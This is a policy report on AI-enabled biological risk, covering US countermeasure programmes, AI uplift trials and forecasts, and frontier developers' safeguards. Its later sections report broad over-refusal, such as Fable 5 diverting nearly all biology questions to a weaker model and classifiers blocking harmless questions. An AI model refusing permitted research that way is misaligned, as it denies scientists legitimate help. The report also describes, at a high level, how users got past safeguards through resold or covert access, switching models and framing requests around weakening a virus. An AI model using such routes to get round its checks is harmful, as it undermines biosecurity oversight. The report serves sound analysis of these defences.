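# Preventing AI misuse or building countermeasures: how to divide the effort against biological threats

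## Two ways to reduce biological risk from AI, and the US programmes that buy countermeasures

Biologists use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read the literature, plan experiments and design vaccines, and a person who wanted to start an epidemic could try to use the same systems. *AI uplift* is how much using AI increases a person's ability to carry out a task, here a harmful biological one. AI developers can make their systems harder to misuse, which lowers the chance of an attack, and governments can have vaccines, drugs and protective equipment ready, which lowers the harm of an outbreak whatever its source. Money, attention and time are limited, so someone has to decide how much to give each approach.

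A safeguard built into an AI system affects only attacks that would have relied on that system, but when it works, nobody falls ill. A stockpiled vaccine helps just as much against an attack planned without AI, a laboratory accident or a natural outbreak. However, it has to match the disease, and most people receive it only once the disease is spreading.

### From intent to harm

To cause an epidemic, a person has to learn what to do, obtain biological material, produce something dangerous and release it. The disease then has to spread to cause mass illness. Each measure acts at a particular one of these stages.

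*Model safeguards*, the measures AI developers use to prevent misuse, act earliest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the main ones in a brief on biological risk. In refusal training, developers train a model on examples and human ratings until it declines dangerous requests. Classifiers are filters, often AI models themselves, that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, because each message may look harmless on its own. Vetted access reserves some capabilities for users who have verified their identity. A *refusal* is when a model declines to answer, whether because of its training or a filter, and an *over-refusal* is a refusal of legitimate work such as vaccine research. Developers pay for safeguards, but over-refusals also make scientists' work harder.

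Most of these measures work only when users access the model through its developer. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it without the developer's monitoring. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but further training can undo it. The Forum, whose members have an interest in presenting their safeguards well, concedes that safeguards on proprietary models may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without any.

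The next barrier is DNA order screening, in which firms that make DNA to order compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity, at their own expense. When the Forum wrote its brief, screening was not legally required, and some firms did not do it. The Forum argues for combining such barriers with model safeguards because they fail for unrelated reasons, so getting past a chatbot's refusals does not help someone get past a DNA supplier's checks.

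Detection means the testing and disease reporting that reveal an outbreak and identify its cause. In the United States, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) leads this work and also funds state and local health departments.

A *medical countermeasure* is a vaccine, drug, diagnostic or protective device for use against a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. Taxpayers fund nearly all of the work on countermeasures that have no ordinary market. Within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the National Institutes of Health pay for early research, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) pays for late development, purchase and storage, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product may go on the market (ASPR, *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget*, 2026).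 Congress gave HHS $6.7 billion for all of this work in fiscal year 2025.

Unlike most vaccines and drugs, protective equipment such as respirators works even if nobody knows the pathogen in advance. Such defences, which include air cleaning, are called *pathogen-agnostic*. Hospitals and employers buy protective equipment for everyday use, and the federal government keeps a reserve.

AI companies therefore pay for the first of these measures and taxpayers for most of the later ones, so money that a developer saves on classifiers does not go towards vaccines. Governments have to decide what to require of developers and what to buy themselves. The two approaches compete mainly for legislators' time and a small pool of biosecurity specialists.

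A government can stockpile finished doses, or it can pay for *countermeasure capacity*, the ability to develop, make, store and deliver countermeasures in time. A country with large stockpiles but little capacity is ready for the diseases it expected and few others.

### Why the market does not supply countermeasures

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores made 22 people in the United States ill and killed five of them. The government concluded that it needed more countermeasures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, industry representatives argued that few existed because diseases such as anthrax occur too rarely to justify the hundreds of millions of dollars that a new treatment costs.

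Without an attack, the only substantial customer for a countermeasure is a government that chooses to buy in advance. Kadlec (2013), in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*, a policy brief in favour of keeping the programme, lists what a company wants to know before it enters such a market: how much the government will buy and at what profit, whether Congress will keep providing the money, and who is liable if the product injures someone. Unclear answers add to the risk of an already risky business. According to Kadlec, a new drug or vaccine costs more than $1 billion and takes over ten years to develop. Even at the 50 largest drug companies, only about one candidate in six gets through clinical trials as both safe and effective. Failures also tend to come late, after most of the money has been spent, with 43 per cent in the final phase of trials and another 23 per cent after the company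 has applied for a licence.

Suppose a company must spend $300 million to find out whether a product works, and the chance of success is one in six. For the company to break even on average, a buyer must pay about $1.8 billion above the cost of production for a successful product. A large company can spread this risk over many products, most of them sold to ordinary customers. Small biotechnology companies are often the ones willing to work on rare threats, and those with a single product have no way to spread the risk.

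Proof of efficacy is a further obstacle. Researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to smallpox or inhalational anthrax, and there are seldom enough natural cases for a trial. Since 2002 the FDA has had a separate route for such products, the Animal Rule, under which it can accept animal studies as evidence that a drug or vaccine works. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* gives four conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent does its damage and how the product prevents it.
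- The effect appears in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that is a well-characterised model.
- The study measures something clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, usually survival or the prevention of severe illness.
- Data on how the product behaves in animals and in humans allow the choice of an effective human dose.

The company must still show that the product is safe in people. It must also plan to study the product's benefit in patients if an emergency makes that feasible, and the label must tell patients that the evidence of efficacy comes only from animals. The FDA has approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat and treatments for inhalational anthrax under this rule. Buyers and patients have to rely on the animal results until an outbreak makes it possible to test whether the product works in people.

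### How a BioShield purchase works

Congress created *Project BioShield* in July 2004 in response to the companies' complaint. The programme contracts to buy countermeasures that have no other market, often before they are licensed. It uses *advance purchase contracts*, which are promises to buy a named firm's product if it meets set requirements.

A purchase begins at the Department of Homeland Security, which determines which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents pose a "material threat" to the population serious enough to affect national security. The department had made that finding for 13 agents by 2007, according to *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. The total is now 17. The finding does not rank the threats or require any purchase.

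HHS then judges how exposure to the agent would affect public health, whether a countermeasure is necessary and whether a suitable one exists. The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, an interagency body that HHS set up in 2006, prioritizes the threats. If no suitable countermeasure is available, the two departments can jointly ask the president to approve a call for one. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 247d–6b*, their proposal should specify, as far as practicable, the number of doses needed, the minimum safety and effectiveness, and the approximate price. By 2013, Kadlec notes, the president had delegated the approval to the director of the Office of Management and Budget.

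HHS must then determine whether a particular product qualifies, considering how much of it the stockpile needs, whether a manufacturer can deliver that quantity in time, and whether the product lacks a significant commercial market. HHS can sign a contract for an unlicensed product if it expects licensure within ten years, up from eight under the original law.

The contract fixes a quantity and a price, and the government pays mainly on delivery. At first the programme paid only after the company had delivered a product that met the requirements. GAO noted that BioShield removed the *market risk*, that nobody would buy a successful product, but left the company with the *development risk*, that the product would fail. The first contract, for an anthrax vaccine from the small company VaxGen, ended without a delivery. In December 2006 Congress added payments for milestones reached during development.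 Under the current law HHS may advance up to 10 per cent of the contract's value, which the company must repay if it fails to perform. HHS may also pay 5 per cent for each milestone, which the company keeps. Payments before delivery cannot exceed half the contract's value. On a $200 million contract that means an advance of up to $20 million, $10 million for each milestone, and at least $100 million that depends on delivery.

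The law also allows HHS to pay a lower price for doses that are not yet licensed, then pay more once they are. HHS can also pay the company a fee to keep spare domestic manufacturing capacity. Delivered products go to the federal stockpile or stay in the manufacturer's storage under government ownership.

An unlicensed product in a stockpile is useful only if doctors may lawfully give it to patients, which *emergency use authorization* makes possible. The secretary of homeland security, defense or health first determines that an emergency or a serious threat exists, and the health secretary declares that it justifies emergency authorizations. According to *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), a history from the Food and Drug Law Institute, the FDA must then conclude that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that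 no adequate approved alternative is available. Ordinary approval requires far stronger proof of effectiveness. Emergency authorization can cover any medical product, whether or not BioShield paid for it. One early authorization let postal workers who had volunteered to deliver medicines in an emergency keep antibiotic kits.

The procedure is designed for known agents. A new pathogen, natural or engineered, would not be on the list of material threats, so a product against it would not usually qualify for a BioShield contract until the Department of Homeland Security added the pathogen. The law makes an exception for products that already hold an emergency use authorization. This helps during an emergency but gives companies no reason to start work years earlier. ASPR has been shifting its plans towards products that work against many threats. Those products and work on emerging infectious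 diseases make up about 65 per cent of the spending that ASPR and its partner agencies estimate they need for 2025 to 2029.

### From a ten-year fund to annual budgets

Companies had asked whether Congress would reliably provide the money. Congress at first took the unusual step of appropriating $5.593 billion in advance, for purchases from fiscal year 2004 through fiscal year 2013. But it later took back or transferred $2.291 billion of this, about two-fifths, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the transfers, $1.825 billion, paid for late-stage development of countermeasures, and smaller sums went to influenza preparedness and basic research.

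When the ten years ended, Congress moved BioShield to annual appropriations, beginning with $255 million for 2014. A 2019 law authorised $7.1 billion over ten years, but an authorisation provides no money, and Congress still decides the amount each year. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) gives the recent figures for BioShield and for the two bodies on either side of it in the chain, one that develops products and one that stores them:

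| Fiscal year | BARDA development funds | Project BioShield | Strategic National Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $950 million | $820 million | $965 million |
| 2024 | $1,015 million | $825 million | $980 million |
| 2025 | $1,015 million | $825 million | $980 million |
| 2026 | $1,050 million | $850 million | $1,000 million |
| 2027 (president's request, including staff costs) | $760 million | $725 million | $1,000 million |

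BioShield's 2026 budget is well above the original fund's average of about $560 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. But companies have lost certainty about future funding, because a contract can run for ten years and they can't know what Congress will provide in later years.

The programmes' legal basis is also unsettled. In November 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn introduced a bill to renew the wider preparedness law. According to Trahan's office, that law's core authorities expired in 2023, which left agencies and suppliers uncertain (*Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). But ASPR lists the authorisations for BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile as indefinite, and purchases have continued.

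### BARDA and the Strategic National Stockpile

Congress created the *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* (BARDA) in December 2006, in the same law that allowed milestone payments. BARDA, now part of ASPR, runs BioShield purchases and also funds the late stages of development, which the industry calls the "valley of death" because costs are highest there and small companies most often run out of money. A typical product starts on BARDA's development funds and moves to a BioShield contract once it is mature enough, so the government now carries part of the development risk that the 2004 law left with the company.

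The *Strategic National Stockpile* is the federal reserve of medicines, vaccines and medical supplies for emergencies. Congress first funded it in 1998 as the National Pharmaceutical Stockpile, and the CDC ran it from 1999. ASPR runs it today, and the inventory is worth $11.9 billion. The stockpile supplements state, city and hospital supplies, and ASPR describes it as a short-term buffer for when the normal supply falls short. By law it includes protective equipment as well as drugs and vaccines, but in 2025 ASPR closed two warehouses that had held such equipment, partly to free money for other uses.

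BioShield money covers the first purchase of a product, but once the FDA has approved it, the stockpile's annual budget may have to cover storage and the replacement of expired doses. Two products have recently moved to the stockpile's budget, and ASPR expects up to eleven more to follow by 2029. ASPR acknowledges that this budget has not kept pace, and that products with no commercial market may disappear, wasting the public money already spent on developing them. ASPR and its partners, deliberately leaving aside competing priorities, estimate that the stockpile needs about $2.05 billion for 2027. The president requested $1 billion for that year.

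## How much AI adds to biological risk: trials and forecasts

In early 2025 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, began to outscore biologists on difficult written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 per cent correctly, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists working within their own specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). These scores measure what a model knows. To find out how much a person with little training could do with that knowledge, several groups have run trials that gave some participants AI and others only the internet.

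### Written and computer-based work

Two trials from 2024 found that AI had little effect. In OpenAI's trial of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, too small to distinguish from chance. RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that its teams wrote with and without a chatbot. Models have improved so much since then that neither result is a guide to current ones.

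Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a large effect using models from mid-2025 in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most completed one longer task, with or without AI. Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

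Accuracy rose a little over threefold, from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to just over 17 per cent with AI. Zhang and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests the experts had taken. On many tests, however, the models scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the participants were not using the models to their full potential.

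AI made no significant difference in one task, a virology design problem for which every participant received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this paper already contained the information a model would otherwise have helped people find. They also mistakenly left out part of the instructions, so the result is only weak evidence that AI's benefit comes from helping people find information.

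About 90 per cent of the participants with AI did not mention any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards. The trial was also limited because participants knew which condition they were in, and some, unlike most novices, had previously worked on evaluating language models.

AI also helps trained scientists write better plans. In the system card (the safety document released with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a 2026 trial with 33 participants in which PhD-level biologists planned work in a fictional catastrophic scenario. They scored about 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own product, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate how much its model helps with dangerous work.

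### Work at the laboratory bench

Until 2025, trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. In one, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave employees with no laboratory experience a routine exercise, with or without OpenAI's o1 model, and found no significant difference.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a far larger trial for the nonprofit Active Site. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the work itself. The five tasks,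 which used a virus that does not cause disease, together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the developers' safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a seat on the trial's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

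The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so on this result alone, AI could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

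The other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. An effect much above two and a half times is therefore unlikely for novices using those models.

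### Why the results differ

The two large trials used models of the same generation, so model age can't explain the gap between their results. Much of the gap comes from the difference in tasks. Zhang and colleagues scored answers that a participant could take more or less directly from a chatbot, whereas participants in the bench trial had to turn advice into physical work and notice when it was going wrong. Both groups in the bench trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows technique better than text. Two-fifths of the AI group never sent a model a photograph of their work. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

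Novices also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to benefit more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies, and expect specialists to gain mainly speed and breadth. No bench trial as large as the Active Site trial has tested these expectations. In a commentary published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success at novel research is harder to define.

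In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill began with bad advice from the models. One of the central tasks started with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who got that far as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones. Judging by the notebooks, only 29 people went into their final attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41 per cent. People who chose well may also have been more capable in general, in which case the rate for an average novice would be lower.

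Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The bench trial is therefore out of date, at least as evidence of what AI can do now. The trial by Zhang and colleagues is out of date too, and its result probably understates the current effect. As of November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues could only predict that a repeat of the bench trial would find more uplift. Four new leading models came out during the first round of trials, which METR's commentary says cost $1.9 million. The commentary recommends a new round every six months.

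### Skill, materials and intent

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, called the studies then available nascent and often speculative. Sceptics have long argued that lack of information was never the main obstacle to making a pathogen. They most often point to *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. If making a pathogen depends on such knowledge, even a chatbot trained on every textbook can't pass it on. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still regard tacit knowledge and physical execution as substantial barriers.

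Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who also work at SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a procedure in order and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

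The bench trial offers evidence for both sides. Specialists had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves. But more than nine in ten participants in both groups failed to finish the three central tasks in eight weeks. An attacker could take longer, and might need less manual skill in future, since Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which AI-written instructions successfully directed laboratory robots.

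The trials also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. A real attacker would have to obtain all three and then carry out an attack without attracting attention. An AI system can advise on these steps but does not perform them.

Intent is the hardest of these barriers to measure. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to quantify it. He considers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, leaving out states and non-contagious agents such as anthrax. He argues that three technical barriers currently make such attacks very unlikely: identifying a virus capable of causing an epidemic, having the laboratory skill to make it, and planning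 an attack that gets past existing defences. Future AI could lower all three, and specialised biological design tools might help with the first.

Righetti then estimates how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would try in a given year, what share the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He assumes that about three in ten million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try in any year, and an even smaller share of everyone else. From these figures, he estimates a 0.15 per cent chance per year that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic.

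In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and it helps to write satisfactory attack plans. The number of people able to engineer a virus grows from about 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti also assumes a doubling of the tiny share of graduates who would try. The yearly probability rises to 1.0 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the analysis gave lower median estimates, 0.1 per cent without the AI capabilities and 0.6 per cent with them.

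The sceptics are right that these probabilities are low because few people intend to attack. The probabilities still rise as more people become capable. If one person in several million is willing to attack, making ten times as many people capable produces more attackers. Whether AI has reached Righetti's threshold is a separate question. The bench trial, which used different tasks and mostly undergraduates, found no rise in completion with mid-2025 models.

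### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a larger panel about the overall risk. *Superforecasters* are people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and 22 of them took part alongside 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The original paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives their estimates of the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The panel members gave a baseline figure and then revised it under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do. They also estimated the effect of protective measures. The median expert's answers included these:

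| Assumption | Probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both model safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

The 0.4 per cent estimate is a reduction from 1.25 per cent, not from the better-known 1.5 per cent, which rests on a different assumption about AI. It also depends on demanding conditions. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the experts had to assume that leading models were required to be proprietary and were protected against attempts to trick them into answering. They also had to assume that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders.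 The estimate therefore does not apply to a world with equally capable open-weight models.

Most panel members thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Read literally, the survey then implied a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent.

A second survey suggests that forecasters did not in fact raise their estimates that much. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers. Although o3 had passed the earlier threshold by then, the median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is loose because the panel was different and the event was somewhat broader, including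 accidental releases and outbreaks costing $1 trillion as well as those causing at least 100,000 deaths. The unchanged forecast is still a reason to doubt that passing a written test multiplies the risk by five.

Unlike the first panel, which underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, the second overestimated how much AI would help people in the laboratory. Its median prediction was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 per cent, and superforecasters closest, at 16 per cent.

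Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median estimate was 0.7 per cent.

Forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of them put the risk at or below 0.005 per cent a year, or one in 20,000, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. Other panels have given higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 AI experts gave weapons and cyberattacks together more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or at least 2 per cent a year, even with practical countermeasures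 in place. However, that category covers much more than biology, and a financial loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe.

Experience cannot settle the matter soon either, because there is no confirmed case of a deliberate epidemic on this scale from which to calculate a rate. The chance of ten years without one would be 97 per cent if the true risk were 0.3 per cent a year, and 86 per cent if it were 1.5 per cent, so such a decade would barely help to tell the two apart. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which records the conclusions of a specialist workshop, lists the calibration of expert estimates against real outcomes as an unresolved problem. The forecasts are more useful for comparing the same people's estimates under different assumptions. For example, the forecasters expected safeguards and screening together to remove most of the added risk, but this is also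 informed judgement, since nobody has observed the effect.

AI developers have had to act without better numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. METR's commentary supports preparing early, since a good classifier probably takes months to develop and a trial may show that one is needed only after a model is in use. A company can still tighten the safeguards then if it runs the model itself, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

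## What refusals and misuse monitoring have done at frontier AI developers

Anthropic has described in detail how it restricts and monitors use of its Claude models. It introduced a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as IntuitionLabs notes in a report on biologists' access to Claude. Anthropic has revised those protections several times since.

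### How the layers work

Refusal training comes first because it shapes the model itself. Developers collect human ratings of the model's answers, and now often also have a second AI system judge the answers against written principles. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this training changes a model's behavior but does not remove its underlying capabilities.

Classifiers then check requests and answers. To build one, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and block, and trains the classifier on examples based on those rules. The design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has two stages. A simple detector inside the model monitors every exchange while the model writes its answer, and a separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, provides the second check. The separate classifier takes more computing power, so the company avoids running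 it on every exchange.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company also monitors conversations after they take place, pays outsiders who find weaknesses in the classifiers, and has a threat intelligence team. Employees vet customers who want an exemption from the classifiers. If an investigation raises concerns, Anthropic can ban the accounts and pass its findings to other developers or to the authorities. Its less capable models have had fewer protections, mainly refusal training and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Developers use several of these measures together because any one of them can fail.

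OpenAI and Google also match their safeguards to what each model can do. According to the companies' own assessments, summarised in SecureBio's *BioTIER* study (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Google placed Gemini 3 Pro at an alert threshold below the level its policy calls critical, but added precautions anyway. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and found that all four run a filter that can block a request regardless of what the model itself would have done.

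*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) reports that Meta has said its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of requests about biological weapons. That figure means little without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests. In Richter's small test, Claude and Muse Spark blocked four harmless science questions, probably because of single keywords.

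### What the safeguards cost to run

The first version of the classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The 2026 version uses about 3.5 per cent as much computing as the previous generation and refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Testers trying to defeat it found about one serious weakness per 200,000 attempts.

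The running cost to the company is now small. The refusal rate is harder to interpret because it averages over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. Suppose one request in 200 comes from a working biologist, and all the refusals fall on that group. An overall refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would then mean that one in ten of the biologists' requests is refused.

Anthropic accepted a much greater loss of usefulness when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company's tests suggested that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Earlier classifiers had aimed mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons, but the new model's classifier also had to cover research that could serve either medicine or misuse. Anthropic did not yet have a precise classifier for such research, so it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions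 and sent them to a less capable Claude model instead. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic chose to release the model to everyone else and let biology users bear the false positives. Over the following weeks it rewrote the constitution with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. The August update cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework, and to clinicians. The classifier still stops requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 or its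 successor Fable 5.1 for professional biology or drug development.

### Five cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The company says it knows of no earlier public evidence of this kind from a private firm. In each case, the users had got around its ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its account.

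In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants proposed *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, in this case the ability to spread and to escape immunity. Such research can help vaccine developers but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute.

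The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them, and informed the authorities and other AI developers. The operator was back within days. Its platform began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. The chikungunya project also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its later documents.

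In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. Of the five cases, this one provides the best evidence that classifiers reduce AI uplift, although the estimate is the company's own.

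In the third case, an account resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It proposed research on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, disable the immune system. The classifiers did not block it because the application focused on weakening the virus. Knowing which genes to target to weaken a virus is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen those genes.

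The last two cases concerned toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher compiled an atlas of venom molecules and built a system to optimise them, and said the aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants. The same system could have produced paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the identity of some of the proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, so they mostly let both projects proceed. The company banned the accounts in May 2026.

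Anthropic describes these people as working scientists and does not assert that any of them intended harm. In the two toxin cases, it said it imposed the bans under its rule on supported countries. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) repeated the company's phrase that they had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That phrase would also fit much vaccine and antidote research. Anthropic ended the researchers' access although it could not establish whether their work was legitimate.

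The argument for doing so is that a wrongly banned scientist loses a useful assistant, while a weapons programme that goes unnoticed could kill many people. But the same reasoning would justify cutting off most virologists. It also depends on the ban taking the help away, and in the chikungunya case other models were available. Anthropic's rule on supported countries made these decisions easier than they would have been for a customer in Boston, for example.

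Monitoring also produced information that governments might not otherwise have had. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses.

### How consistently models refuse

Two benchmarks from July 2026 allow a comparison between companies. For BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues had 15 experts with doctorates write 542 questions and sort them into three groups. The first group has 249 questions on a narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Marshall and colleagues think no general user should get answers to them. The second has 149 questions about research with legitimate uses that could also be misused, which they think should be answered only for verified scientists. The other 144 are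 harmless, though many are close to the boundary, such as basic questions about virology or the history of biological weapons.

The researchers asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times, and three other AI models judged whether each response contained what the user had asked for. The judges did not assess whether the information was correct or usable, so the results do not measure uplift. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models on 2 July.

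| Model | First two groups refused, first run | First two groups refused, July | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | not repeated | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
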